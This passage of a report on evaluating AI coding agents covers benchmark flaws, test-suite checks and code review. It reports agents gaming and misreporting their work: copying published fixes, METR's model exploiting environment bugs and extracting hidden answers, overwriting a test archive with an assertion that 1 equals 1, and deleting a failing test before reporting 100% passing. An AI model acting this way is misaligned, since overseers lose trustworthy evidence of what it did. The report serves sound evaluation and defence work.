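If 63% of the successes used a retrieved fix, they account for about 55 of the original 87.1 points, yet blocking the sources lowered the score by only 14 points. So the model could apparently solve about three-quarters of those tasks without looking up the answer, though it may have remembered some fixes from training. Dan and colleagues similarly found that an unnamed model, which had copied the published solution on 351 tasks, still solved 237 of them after they blocked GitHub.

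Cursor promotes its own benchmark, built from private code, and gains if people distrust public ones. But Jain's results were worst for Cursor's own model, and others have confirmed the weakness. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes similar fixes, which hide the project history and block GitHub. The rates vary with the set-up. Jain notes that retrieval increased when the prompt told the model to work without stopping, and Dan and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in only 5% of runs with the network open.

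According to The Decoder, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its index of coding agents in June because models had copied solutions. After the firm replaced it with another benchmark, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8. OpenAI withdrew its own recommendation of SWE-bench Pro in July. Its critical audit was therefore also in its commercial interest, but the outside estimates are a reason to believe it.

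Copying a published patch matters when a company uses the score to predict how the agent will do on private code, where nobody has published the answer. If the company only needs the bug fixed, a copied patch may be fine, provided the license allows it, since engineers routinely look up how others solved a problem.

### One model, three scores

METR (2026), an organization that tests what AI models can do, ran into a harder version of this problem in June, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

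GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same agent software. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model made intermediate submissions containing code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

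The estimate depends on how METR scores those runs:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

None of the three ways to score runs in which a model cheated is satisfactory. Counting them as failures can understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it never did. Excluding them removes some of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, and the upper end of the interval then exceeds a year.

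METR normally uses the first treatment, but it does not consider any of these figures robust measurements. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on other benchmark scores and the general trend. OpenAI supplied those scores, and its legal and communications teams had to approve METR's post. METR understood that the teams would check only for confidential material, and says it changed no conclusions in response to their review.

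### A checklist for benchmark builders

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, had already set out what must hold for a score to mean what people take it to mean:

agent has the ability ⇔ agent completes the task ⇔ agent passes the evaluation

*Task validity* is the link between having the ability a task is meant to measure and completing the task. *Outcome validity* is the link between completing the task and passing the tests. A copied fix breaks task validity because the agent completes the task without showing the ability. Tests that are too strict or too lenient break outcome validity because they reject correct solutions or accept incorrect ones.

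Their checklist turns these conditions into specific checks and adds a part on how to report results. Several items apply directly to tests of code:

- People verify that the tests are correct, and an objective measure such as coverage supports their judgment.
- The agent cannot reach the answers, and no data remains from an earlier run.
- An automatic solver completes the task, which shows that a solution exists.
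- Someone investigates odd results, such as agents that fail easy tasks or succeed only on hard ones.
- The published results include simple baselines and an estimate of how much any known flaw affects the score.

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten with reporting. SWE-Lancer stored its tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent could overwrite the archive without the password and score 100% by replacing the tests with an assertion that 1 equals 1. In τ-bench, which simulates customer service, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, because the requests in those tasks were impossible to fulfill and the correct outcome was to change nothing.

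A benchmark can formally meet the checklist's conditions and still contain faulty tasks. Three engineers had reviewed every task in SWE-bench Verified before OpenAI found 82 faulty ones. Measuring coverage would not have exposed those faults either, since a test that requires the name `get_annotation` still executes the right lines. The solver check can also miss overly strict tests, because it shows only that the original fix passes, not that other correct solutions would.

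### What carries over to a company's own suite

Dan and colleagues used a stronger check. Whenever they revised a task's instructions, an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the fix wrote a solution from the new text. They released the revision only if that solution passed the hidden tests. A team could do the same with its refund rule by giving the written request to a colleague who has not seen the code. If the colleague's function returns "pending" and fails, either the request leaves out a detail or the test checks something incidental to the first version.

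Dan and colleagues' 23 engineers spent 404 hours on a review that centered on 200 flagged tasks, or about two hours per task, so a company would probably reserve this method for rules where a mistake would have serious consequences. The method also finds mainly tests that are too strict. To find weak tests, someone has to examine code that passed, which for SWE-bench patches includes asking a project's maintainers whether they would merge the patches.

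Dan and colleagues also stopped grading patches in the environment where the agent had worked. An agent could replace the Python program there with a script that printed "PASSED" and get full marks without changing any source code. They now copy only the agent's patch into a fresh environment and run the tests there. A company's CI server does much the same if it starts from a clean machine.

Companies that compare agents on their own old tickets need further precautions, because they are building a small benchmark of the same kind as SWE-bench. The version history will contain the fix unless someone removes it, and the tests will favor the original developer's solution.

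The fault rates found in these audits do not apply to tests used in everyday engineering work. An agent at work can usually see the tests and ask what a request means, so a strict test delays it, whereas in a benchmark it can lower the agent's score. The audits also do not show whether a company's tests are better or worse than those of popular open-source projects.

Benchmark auditors also had material that a company often lacks. They had a fix that maintainers had accepted for every task and many attempts by different agents for most tasks, and the failed attempts helped them find faulty tests. A team that asks one agent for a new feature has only the request and that agent's code.

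## Trials of methods for checking a test suite

Even that team can check its test suite. It can plant faults in the code and count how many the tests catch, or run new tests on the code from before the change. It can hide some tests from the agent and stop it from editing the rest. If an older program already does the job, the team can compare the new program with it, and once the software is in use, the team can learn from failures. Google and Meta have published field data on planting faults, but the evidence for the other methods comes mostly from benchmarks and small trials.

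### Mutation testing at Google

Mutation testing makes small changes to code, called mutants, to find code that the tests run but don't check. *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) describes how Google made this practical. Google had about two billion lines of code and ran more than 500 million tests a day, so it could not test every possible mutant. Its tool makes mutants only on lines that a developer has just changed and that some test already executes, at most one per line. It shows some of the mutants that the tests failed to detect to the developer and the reviewer, as comments on the change. Google does not calculate an overall mutation score, partly because a percentage didn't show developers what to fix.

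At first, developers judged 85% of the reported mutants unproductive. Some were equivalent mutants, which don't change a program's results. Removing a cache lookup, for example, only makes the program slower. Others could be caught only by a test that nobody wanted, such as a check on the initial capacity of a list. Google added more than a hundred rules to suppress such mutants, and the productive share rose from 15% to 89%. Developers gave explicit feedback on only about 3% of the two million mutants they saw, so the 89% figure may not hold for the rest.

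A surviving mutant matters only if a test written to kill it would also catch real bugs. In *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021) examined this using 1,502 high-priority bugs that Google's developers had fixed. For each bug, they looked for a mutant that survived the tests on the faulty version but was killed once the developer added the fix and its test. They found one for 1,043 bugs, or about 70%. A developer who saw that mutant and wrote a test for it might have found the bug before release, but a retrospective study can't confirm this.

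The researchers also inspected 50 of the bugs that had no such mutant. In 27 cases, a stronger or additional type of mutant might have helped. In the other 23, they could not think of a suitable mutant, for example because the fault was in a configuration or a protocol. They conclude that mutation testing can help a team check whether it has implemented an algorithm correctly, but not whether it has chosen the right one. Analysing these bugs took almost 400,000 mutants and more than 33 million runs of groups of tests, which gives an idea of how much computation mutation testing needs without Google's shortcuts.

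### Tests that Meta generates from mutants

Google's developers wrote the tests for surviving mutants themselves. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool called ACH that writes such tests automatically. ACH starts from a concern, in this case privacy, and an example of a past fault. A language model adds a similar fault to a piece of code. If the existing tests miss the fault and the model judges that the mutant is not equivalent to the original code, it writes a test that passes on the original and fails on the mutant.

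In the last two months of 2024, ACH processed 10,795 classes (units of code) from products such as WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram. It generated 9,095 mutants that compiled and passed the existing tests, classified 4,660 of them as non-equivalent, and produced 571 tests. Almost half of these tests executed no new lines, so a tool that selected tests by added coverage would have discarded them.

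Engineers reviewed 191 of the tests and accepted 73%. The rate was 90% at Messenger and 56% at WhatsApp, which Foster and colleagues think may reflect the teams' different cultures. Reviewers considered only 36% of the tests relevant to privacy but accepted many of the others for covering an awkward case or untested code. The acceptance rate therefore measures how often engineers thought a test was worth keeping, not how many bugs the tests later caught.

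ACH made more equivalent mutants than traditional tools do. A quarter of its 9,095 mutants were identical to the original code. When Foster and colleagues checked a sample of 381 mutants by hand, 36% were equivalent, mostly because the model had only added a comment that the code had a bug. The model's own check found about half of the equivalent mutants, and 96% when combined with a simple filter for identical code and added comments.

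Engineers at Meta never had to deal with the mutants that remained, because they reviewed only tests that had already killed their mutants. Equivalent mutants waste computing time in ACH, but they are a bigger problem for a team that tracks a mutation score. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* points out that unfiltered equivalent mutants keep the score below 100% however good the tests are.

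A smaller team can try a similar loop with a commercial model. Otterson (2026), in *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, had Claude Sonnet 5 write tests for four Python modules, then repeatedly showed it the surviving mutants and asked for tests to kill them. The tests added in these rounds killed an average of 78% of the survivors (95% interval 59% to 94%). Otterson registered the design publicly beforehand, which makes selective reporting less likely, but the sample is small and an AI assistant drafted the paper. The model also saw the mutants it had to kill, so the result is weaker evidence of how well its tests would detect other faults.

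Mutation testing still takes enough resources to limit how often teams use it. The developer in *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* ran most checks continuously during the agent's session but started mutation testing by hand for this reason.

### Tests generated for one change

Like most test generators, ACH discards tests that fail on the current code. Meta later built a system that looks for failing tests instead. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that pass on the code before a proposed change and fail on the code after it. These tests serve only to show that the change has altered some behavior, and developers never add them to the suite.

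In the more successful of two methods, a model identifies what a code change is for and how an attempt at it might go wrong. The model puts those mistakes into the old code to create mutants and writes tests that fail on them. The system then runs the tests on the real change. At least one test failed for 7.9% of the changes tested this way, compared with 4.0% for the other method, in which the model treated the change itself as a mutant.

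Many of these failures reflected changes that the developer had intended. Automated rules and language models therefore ranked the failures, which cut the number that people had to review by about 70%. The team asked 41 engineers whether a particular change in behavior was intended. Eight cases were real bugs, and Becker and colleagues judged that four of these would have caused serious failures in production. Engineers needed only a few minutes to dismiss an intended change. To save computing time, the system runs overnight on spare capacity and only on changes that another model has flagged as high-risk. The figures don't show how many bugs the system missed.

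Suppose an agent tidies up the refund function and accidentally removes the approval rule. A generated test expects "held" for an unapproved $800 refund, which is what the old code returned, but the new code returns "paid". The developer would then get a question such as "Large refunds used to need approval and now they don't. Is that expected?" But if the approval rule is new and the agent mistakenly sets the limit at $5,000, the function pays the $800 refund both before and after the change, so the developer gets no question about it.

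### Running new tests on the old code

The before-and-after check takes much less work. An engineer runs a new test on the code from before the change, where it should fail, and then on the new code, where it should pass. The strong refund test meets both conditions, because the old function returns "paid" instead of "held". The "not None" test doesn't, because it also passes on the old code.

The test also has to fail for the right reason. *SWE-Factory* (2025), a system that builds coding tasks for training and benchmarks, counted a test run as a failure if it ended with an error. In one case, an import error stopped all 21 tests from starting on the old code, so the run counted as a failure although no test had checked anything. The same can happen with any new feature. If the refund function did not exist before the change, even the "not None" test would fail on the old code.

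*Before You Scale AI-Written Testing*, a team's account of a trial on its own product, applies the same idea to old bugs. The team restored bugs it had already fixed and ran AI-written suites on the product with and without each bug. For one of the two requirements tested, all four sets of instructions given to the test-writing agent produced suites that caught the bug. For the other, only one set did, because the bug appeared only in an internal state that ordinary use rarely creates. Two of the suites for that second requirement, one with twenty tests and one with five, looked professional and passed on the released product, but only one of them caught the restored bug.

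The team considered more than 200 fixed bugs and shortlisted 15, but only two produced a clean difference when restored. The trial covered one product and one model, so it can't show how often AI-written suites miss bugs. The account also recommends running each new bug-fix test on the main branch, where the bug still exists, before allowing a merge, but the trial did not measure how well this works in daily use.

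According to *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (2026), earlier research found that filtering an agent's patches with tests that pass the check substantially raises the share of accepted patches that are correct. But a test may cover only one symptom of a bug and lead the agent to a partial fix.

### A wrong suite that passes both checks

Before the change, the function paid every refund. Suppose the agent misreads the refund limit as $50 and writes three tests based on its own code.

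| Test | Old code, no limit | Agent's code, $50 limit | Correct code, $500 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unapproved $80 returns "held" | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Unapproved $50 returns "paid" | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Approved $800 returns "paid" | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The $80 test is fault-enforcing, but the before-and-after check accepts it because it fails on the old code and passes on the new. A gate that required every new test to fail on the old code would accept this test and reject the other two, which are correct.

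The three tests also kill all five mutants from the earlier refund example when a tool makes them from the agent's function. For example, the $80 test fails if the condition becomes `False`, and the $50 test fails if `>` becomes `>=`. The mutation score is 100%, as it was for the tests of the $5,000 limit. This shows that the suite detects changes to the agent's code, but not that the tests check for the right behavior.

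The before-and-after check does better if the agent reads the limit as $5,000. In that case, the test that enforces the fault expects "paid" for an unapproved $800 refund and passes on the old code. But many correct tests also pass on the old code, such as one that checks that the shop still pays small refunds. A team can therefore investigate every new test that passes on the old code, but it can't reject them all.

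In the experiment on SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, Charoosaei and colleagues compared the fault-enforcing cases with the code from before the pull request where they could, and the faulty behavior was new in 99.8% of those cases. They did not try using the before-and-after check to screen tests, but it would probably have accepted most of these, since the old code did not behave as the tests required.

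Daily AI in Testing Briefing's *Compound Maintainer Gates for AI Coding Agents* (2026) proposes combining the two checks. New tests would have to fail on the old code and kill at least 75% of a set of mutants. Two further checks would limit the size of the change and the packages it installs. No trial supports the proposal. The $80 test would pass the first check, and the three tests together would pass the second if a tool made the mutants from the agent's code.

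### Held-out acceptance tests

An acceptance test checks whether the software does what its requester wanted. To build a held-out suite, someone who has not seen the agent's code writes acceptance tests from the request and stores them where the agent can't read them. In the refund example, testing unapproved refunds of $80, $500 and $501 would expose both the $50 and the $5,000 misreadings.

In the *FeatureArc* benchmark (2026), agents added features to a project in stages, and their own tests were a poor guide to whether a new feature worked. When an agent finished a stage with its own tests passing, the code passed the hidden tests for that feature only 52.7% of the time, or 24.5% if the agent had failed the previous stage. Among attempts at the same stage of the same task, those that passed the agent's final tests passed the hidden tests 52.9% of the time, compared with 47.9% for those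 that failed the agent's tests.

Running the right test file helps only a little. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined 893 runs by a Qwen model. When the agent's first passing test run used the file or module that contained the hidden tests, 28% of the patches still failed those tests. *TDD-Agent* (2026), which studied a system that writes both tests and code, suggests a reason. Most of the system's failed attempts passed its own tests, because it had revised the code and tests until they agreed, while both left out part of the required behavior.

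Held-out tests can also reject good work. In *SWE-Duel* (2026), one agent plants a bug and writes a hidden test for it, and another agent tries to repair the bug. Two of the researchers reviewed 50 repairs that had failed only the hidden bug tests. In 45 cases the agent had missed the bug, in three the test had wrongly rejected a valid repair, and two were unclear. A team would therefore need someone to check each failure before sending the work back.

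Held-out tests lose value when the agent learns about their failures. Suppose the agent set the limit at $5,000 and the held-out test for an unapproved $800 refund fails. If someone pastes the error into the agent's session, the agent might correct the limit to $500, but it might instead set it to $799 or add a special case for $800. All three versions pass the rerun, so a pass is now evidence only about $800 refunds. A pass on the first run would have been evidence about large refunds in general, because the agent did not know which amount the test used.

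Telling the agent only that a test failed reveals less, but an agent that can resubmit without limit may eventually pass by chance, as in the resampling calculation. The team could instead restate the rule in words, move the $800 test to the visible suite, and write a new held-out test for another amount, such as $650. That would preserve some independent evidence, but someone would have to keep writing tests. This procedure is an untested proposal based on the reasoning above.

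### Tests that the agent cannot edit

Teams can prevent an agent from weakening or deleting existing tests. A hook can block edits to test files while the agent works, or the CI server can restore the approved versions before running them. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026) describes an agent that did both while repairing failing tests. It replaced a check that a value was exactly 5 with a weaker one. In another suite, it removed a navigation test after several failed repairs, then reported that 100% of the remaining tests passed. The paper recommends that a person approve any change to an assertion or to the set of tests.

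In the trial with restored bugs, the agent could have changed a test merely to make it pass in 14 of the 18 sessions, but *Before You Scale AI-Written Testing* reports that it never did. The instructions allowed the agent to leave a test failing if it explained why the product was wrong. This result fits those from ImpossibleBench, where some models cheated much less once they could stop and report a problem. However, the trial used only one model and had no comparison group without the instructions.

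Protecting the test files doesn't stop the agent from writing special cases for the test inputs or improve the new tests it adds. It also preserves outdated tests, such as those for the $500 limit after the shop has lowered it to $300. Unless the agent can propose a new test for a person to approve, it may keep the old limit to make the suite pass.

### Comparison with a reference program

A team replacing an existing system can use the old program as the oracle, giving both programs the same inputs and investigating any difference. If the shop had an older refund program with the correct limit, it could compare the two programs on every whole-dollar refund from $1 to $10,000, with and without approval. The $50 misreading would produce 450 differences, and the $5,000 misreading would produce 4,500.

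The team can also run the agent's tests on the reference program. The $80 test, which passed both the before-and-after check and mutation testing, would fail because the old program pays that refund. Either the test or the reference program is wrong, so someone has to check the rule.

The comparison reveals a difference only if the chosen inputs trigger it. The results from Egashira and colleagues suggest that an agent may choose inputs poorly even when it has a reference program to run.

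A faulty reference program can make tests worse. In *SpecGuardBench* (2026), agents built checks from a written specification and could consult a working program as a reference. When the researchers supplied a program that violated the specification, every agent's checks became 19 to 31 percentage points less faithful to it. On 12–41% of the tasks, depending on the agent, the checks rejected a correct program. The agents had partly treated the faulty program's behavior as the requirement. A new feature also has no older program to serve as a reference, and a second version written for that purpose may share the first one's mistakes, as in N-version programming.

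### Learning from production incidents

Failures in use can reveal rules that neither the agent nor the test writer thought of. After an incident, an engineer writes a test that reproduces the fault, confirms that the test fails on the faulty version, and keeps it in the suite once it passes on the fixed version. The engineer can also look for the existing test that should have caught the fault and find out why it did not.

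In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests*, an AI model wrote tests using the bug description and the developer's fix. The study concludes that test generation is most useful when someone is fixing a bug, because the cause is known by then and this information is already available. It did not test whether the method prevents different bugs.

Past incidents can also help a team look for related faults. Meta's ACH used earlier privacy faults as models for its mutants. *Before You Scale AI-Written Testing* suggests keeping a small bank of restored bugs and running the tests against it whenever the team changes the model or instructions that produce them. Restored bugs revealed weak suites in the trial, but the permanent bank is still a proposal.

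This method works only after the software has failed and somebody has noticed the failure. If the shop sets its approval limit at $50, managers will soon complain about the small refunds waiting for them. If it sets the limit at $5,000, a customer who receives an unapproved $800 refund has no reason to complain, so the error may stay hidden until someone checks the accounts.

### What each method can find

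The table compares the methods against the three ways a test suite fails its purpose. The judgments are based on the trials and on how each method works. The last column gives the kind of evidence behind each method.

| Method | Missing or wrong check | Drift | Gaming | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutation testing | Finds weak assertions, but not a misread rule | Finds tests that have become weaker, but not outdated rules | Can reveal weakened or deleted tests, but not special cases in the code | Field data from Google and Meta |
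| Tests generated for one change | Find unintended changes, but not a misread new rule | Miss a changed rule if nobody changes the code | Find special cases that alter old behavior | Field data from Meta |
| New tests on old code | Finds tests that don't check the change, but accepts wrong new expectations | Does not check old tests | Finds empty new tests, but not special cases | One small trial with restored bugs; use as a merge gate is a proposal |
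| Held-out acceptance tests | Find errors in the rules that they cover | Find outdated code only if someone updates the tests | Find special cases until the agent learns of the failures | Benchmarks; replacing tests after feedback is a proposal |
| Protected test files | Do not find them | Prevent weakening, but preserve outdated tests | Prevent edits and deletions, but not special cases | Benchmarks and case studies |
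| Reference program | Finds wrong expectations if the reference is right | Misleads if the reference is outdated | Finds special cases if the comparison uses other inputs | Benchmarks |
| Production incidents | Reveal errors that somebody notices | Reveal outdated rules after a complaint | Reveal missing behavior after it causes trouble | An experiment on 29 known bugs; a permanent bug bank is a proposal |

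## Tests and review in repositories where agents work

Public repositories offer some evidence of how often agents change tests in everyday projects and whether anyone reads those tests before a merge, which benchmarks and small trials can't show. They keep each pull request with its tests and review comments. Agents often leave traces there, such as a branch name that starts with "codex/" or a line that names the agent as co-author, and researchers have used these traces to collect thousands of agents' pull requests. But nobody assigned the work at random, so agents and people may have had different tasks.

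### How often agents change the tests

*Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 4,882 pull requests by five agents in Java and Python projects. Of the 4,387 that changed the program itself, 49.6% also changed tests.

Without a comparison, that share is hard to call high or low. Some changes need no new test. The dataset classifies 38% of the Java changes without tests as documentation work, and 12% of the Python ones as refactoring, which reorganizes code without changing what it does.

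*Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compares 18,375 merged pull requests in which an agent took part with a human baseline of 95,759 that showed no trace of one, all from the same 391 Java projects. Overall, the two groups changed tests almost equally often, in 60.1% and 59.4% of pull requests. But for changes of equal size within a typical project, 55.0% of agents' pull requests changed tests, against 45.8% of people's.

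This difference doesn't show in the overall figures, mainly because agents did more of their work in projects that test less. Suppose people change tests in 80% of their pull requests in one project and 20% in another, while agents do so in 90% and 30%. If people split their pull requests evenly between the two projects, and agents make a third of theirs in the first and two-thirds in the second, both groups change tests in 50% of their pull requests overall.

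So agents don't seem to skip tests more often than people do, at least in these projects. Most of the projects were small, with a median of three contributors. The study covers only merged work, and some of the "human" pull requests may contain code that agents wrote without leaving a trace. Developers may also give agents the tasks that are easiest to test, which would raise the agents' figure regardless of how readily they write tests.

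Agents also differ in how often they include tests in their pull requests. *An Empirical Study of Tests in Agentic Pull Requests* (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026) examined about 33,600 pull requests from AIDev, a public collection of agents' work, in GitHub projects with more than 100 stars. The share that added or modified a test file rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July, when it was 58% for Codex and 23% for Cursor. Some of the difference arises because agents do different kinds of work, and documentation changes rarely include tests. But the share also varied among pull requests for new features, from 30% for Cursor to 58% for Claude Code. These figures describe the agents of early 2025.

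Haque and colleagues also checked whether later commits (saved sets of changes) revised the tests an agent had first submitted. This happened in 4% of Codex's pull requests with tests and 59% of Devin's. The researchers read such revisions as a sign that the first tests were insufficient. Codex's low rate is weak evidence that its first tests were good, because half of its pull requests with tests closed within about 36 seconds, which left little time to revise them.

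### Whether the tests reach the new code

A changed test file may have nothing to do with the changed code, so *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* measured which of the agents' new lines the tests executed. The researchers first ran only the project's existing tests on the merged pull requests they could execute, 213 in Java and 1,664 in Python. Where the agent had also changed tests, they ran the suite with and without those changes.

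| Measure | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| New lines that existing tests execute | 61.5% | 27.0% |
| Coverage without the agent's test changes, where it made any | 70.5% | 24.8% |
| Coverage with them | 86.1% | 34.5% |
| Pull requests in which they raised coverage | 35.9% | 22.5% |
| Lines in error-handling blocks that no test executes | 86.0% | 81.0% |

In 65% of the Python pull requests, existing tests executed none of the new lines. Passing those tests may show that the rest of the program still works, but it provides almost no evidence about the new code.

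The agents' own tests often did not run the new lines that existing tests missed. In some Java changes, existing tests already executed every new line, so coverage could not improve. In Python, three-quarters of the pull requests that did not improve coverage did add new tests, but those tests ran other code. The study does not establish why.

Error handling, the code that runs when something goes wrong, was the weakest area in both languages. For instance, this code runs when the refund function can't reach the payment service. Testing it takes extra work because the test has to cause the failure first, so people may neglect these lines too. The study has no human comparison to settle this.

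Milanese and colleagues compared agents with people on Java code in general. In pull requests that changed both code and tests, the full suite executed 51.3% of the agents' new lines and 48.1% of people's. The uncertainty range runs from 3 points lower for agents to 9 points higher, so there is no clear difference. Low coverage of new code seems to come more from the habits of these projects than from the agents. Coverage is also only an upper limit on what the tests check, as the low mutation scores in TestSuiteBench showed.

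### Old tests that nobody updates

Agents and people differ more clearly in what they do to existing tests. Within the same Java project, agents' pull requests were 5 to 8 percentage points less likely than people's to modify an existing test and 1 to 4 points less likely to delete one. They were 7 to 10 points more likely to add a new test.

This pattern could let a test suite become outdated without any test failing. Suppose the shop lowers its approval limit from $500 to $300 and an agent updates the function. The old test for an $800 refund still passes, because $800 is above both limits. Nothing prompts the agent to look at it, although the suite has no test for refunds between $300 and $500, where the rule changed. Milanese and colleagues cite a benchmark study by Shang and colleagues in which three coding agents could repair failing tests but did worst on tests that still passed and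 no longer checked the updated behavior.

It is unclear whether outdated tests are accumulating in real projects, because developers may maintain existing tests themselves and give agents the tasks that need new ones. Finding out would require tracking the same test suites over time, which Milanese and colleagues leave to future work.

### Weakened, deleted and mocked tests

Some agents in the benchmarks passed by editing or removing tests. Agents also removed tests in one group of Java pull requests in the coverage study, deleting 82 and adding 31. Existing tests had left some of the new lines in these pull requests uncovered, and the agents' test changes did not raise coverage.

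That count comes from at most 41 pull requests, and deleting a test can be legitimate. Milanese and colleagues cite research from 2012 which found that human developers deleted failing tests more often than they repaired them, usually because the code being tested was gone. In their own, much larger sample, agents' pull requests deleted tests less often than people's did.

Milanese and colleagues also found that 0.79% of the test methods modified in agents' pull requests lost all their assertions, compared with 0.49% in people's. A few projects account for much of this. In most projects it happened less often in agents' pull requests than in people's, but in seven it clearly happened more often. Some of these assertions may have moved into a shared helper function, but the researchers did not check for this.

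This measure does not detect subtler weakening. If an agent changed the refund test to check for "not None" instead of "held", the test would still have an assertion. The new line would even count as an added assertion in the study. Agents' pull requests added assertions in 23.5% of modified test methods, compared with 19.6% for people's. Milanese and colleagues conclude that their data do not show whether agents weaken tests more often than developers do.

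Even when a project's history clearly shows that an agent deleted an assertion, it doesn't show why. The agent may have wanted to make the suite pass, misunderstood the request or followed a developer's instruction. The sample also contains only merged work, so it misses any tampering that a reviewer caught and rejected.

Of the test methods that agents added, 6.4% had no assertions, compared with 10.6% of those that people added. Part of that gap may again come from helper functions, which people's tests used somewhat more.

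Mocks, which stand in for real components, are another possible weakness. A refund test might replace the payment service with a mock that always reports success, so that the test runs quickly and moves no money. But the test would still pass if the real service began rejecting every refund. In *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, Hora and Robbes (2026) analyzed 1.2 million commits from 2025 in TypeScript, JavaScript and Python projects. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of agent commits added mocks, compared with 26% of non-agent commits.

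The study does not show that this is too many. It detects mocks by names such as "fake" or "stub", and it counts a commit with one new mock the same as one with fifty. It also pools projects, and the gap was smaller (36% against 28%) in projects where agents were more active. Milanese and colleagues found no clear difference in Java, though their estimate is too imprecise to rule one out.

### Review at a company that doubled its output

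When tests miss a fault, a human reviewer may still catch it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks code review at a mid-sized software company, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year using AI. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

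| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Pull requests that merged | 91% | 85% |
| Received any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Received a human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Received an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

AI accounted for only part of the doubling. When He and colleagues compared each developer's output with their own earlier output and adjusted for company-wide changes, their main estimate was a 1.46-fold increase. Even that figure is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using the tools.

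The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so the load on each reviewer doubled. People still approved about half of all pull requests without commenting. The reviews that shrank were the ones with comments. Reviewers who approved without commenting may have read the code carefully, but we can't tell from the record whether they did.

Pull requests that the company labeled as AI-written were about as likely to receive a human review as other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They drew 9% more human comments and took 20% longer to go from the first human review to the merge. Over time, reviewers paid less attention to all code, not only the AI-written code, presumably because all of it competed for their time. A comparison of AI and human pull requests within one month would miss that decline.

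The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat, but the share of pull requests that did not merge rose from 9% to 15%. In any case, merge rate is a poor measure of quality when the review that determines it has become lighter.

### Why flat revert rates are weak evidence

A revert undoes a change after it has merged, often because the change caused a problem. At this company, the share of pull requests that were reverts stayed flat or fell slightly. That would be reassuring if teams noticed and reverted a constant share of faulty changes, but the rate depends on three things:

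revert rate = share of changes with a fault × share of faults noticed × share of noticed faults reverted

Suppose 4% of changes have a fault, and the team notices half of those faults and reverts half of the ones it notices. The revert rate is 1%. If the share of faulty changes doubles to 8%, but the team reads less carefully and notices only a quarter of the faults, the revert rate is still 1%. The team could easily miss a fault like the $5,000 limit in the refund function.

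Fast growth also distorts the rate, because new pull requests enter the total at once, while their faults may take months to appear. At the company, reverts per developer increased by 1.4 times, but pull requests of all kinds increased by 1.8 times, so reverts fell as a share of the total. He and colleagues add that the AI label may be applied more often to safer changes, which would make AI-written work look better than it is.

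A team can also repair a faulty change instead of reverting it, and coding agents make repairs easy. In the study by He and colleagues, bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than any other kind. The researchers had no records from the company's issue tracker, so they can't tell whether developers were clearing old bugs or fixing new ones.

They did test whether AI-written changes led to more repairs. In the week after merging an AI-written change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so they were apparently just busier. This comparison doesn't count fixes by colleagues or link a fix to the lines it corrected. Together with the revert rate, it is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it doesn't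 rule out a slow decline or many undiscovered faults.

### Review in other organizations

Written comments have also declined outside this company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organizations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Human comments per thousand lines fell for all types of pull request, with or without a trace of AI. AI pull requests were also less likely to receive a formal human review, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it.

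*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79.0% of merged open-source pull requests made by a person with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. The study reports that work done without AI received more reviewing effort.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) seems to show the opposite. Pull requests from four of the five agents it studied received more comments on average than people's, although the agents' merged faster. Both results can be true, because a few long discussions raise the average even if most pull requests receive no comments. The paper suggests that fast merges may reflect small, well-defined tasks, which would also need less review.

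### What developers report

Surveys record what developers believe about their work, which may differ from what actually happens. He et al. note that early code-completion tools had modest or no measurable effects even though developers viewed them favorably.

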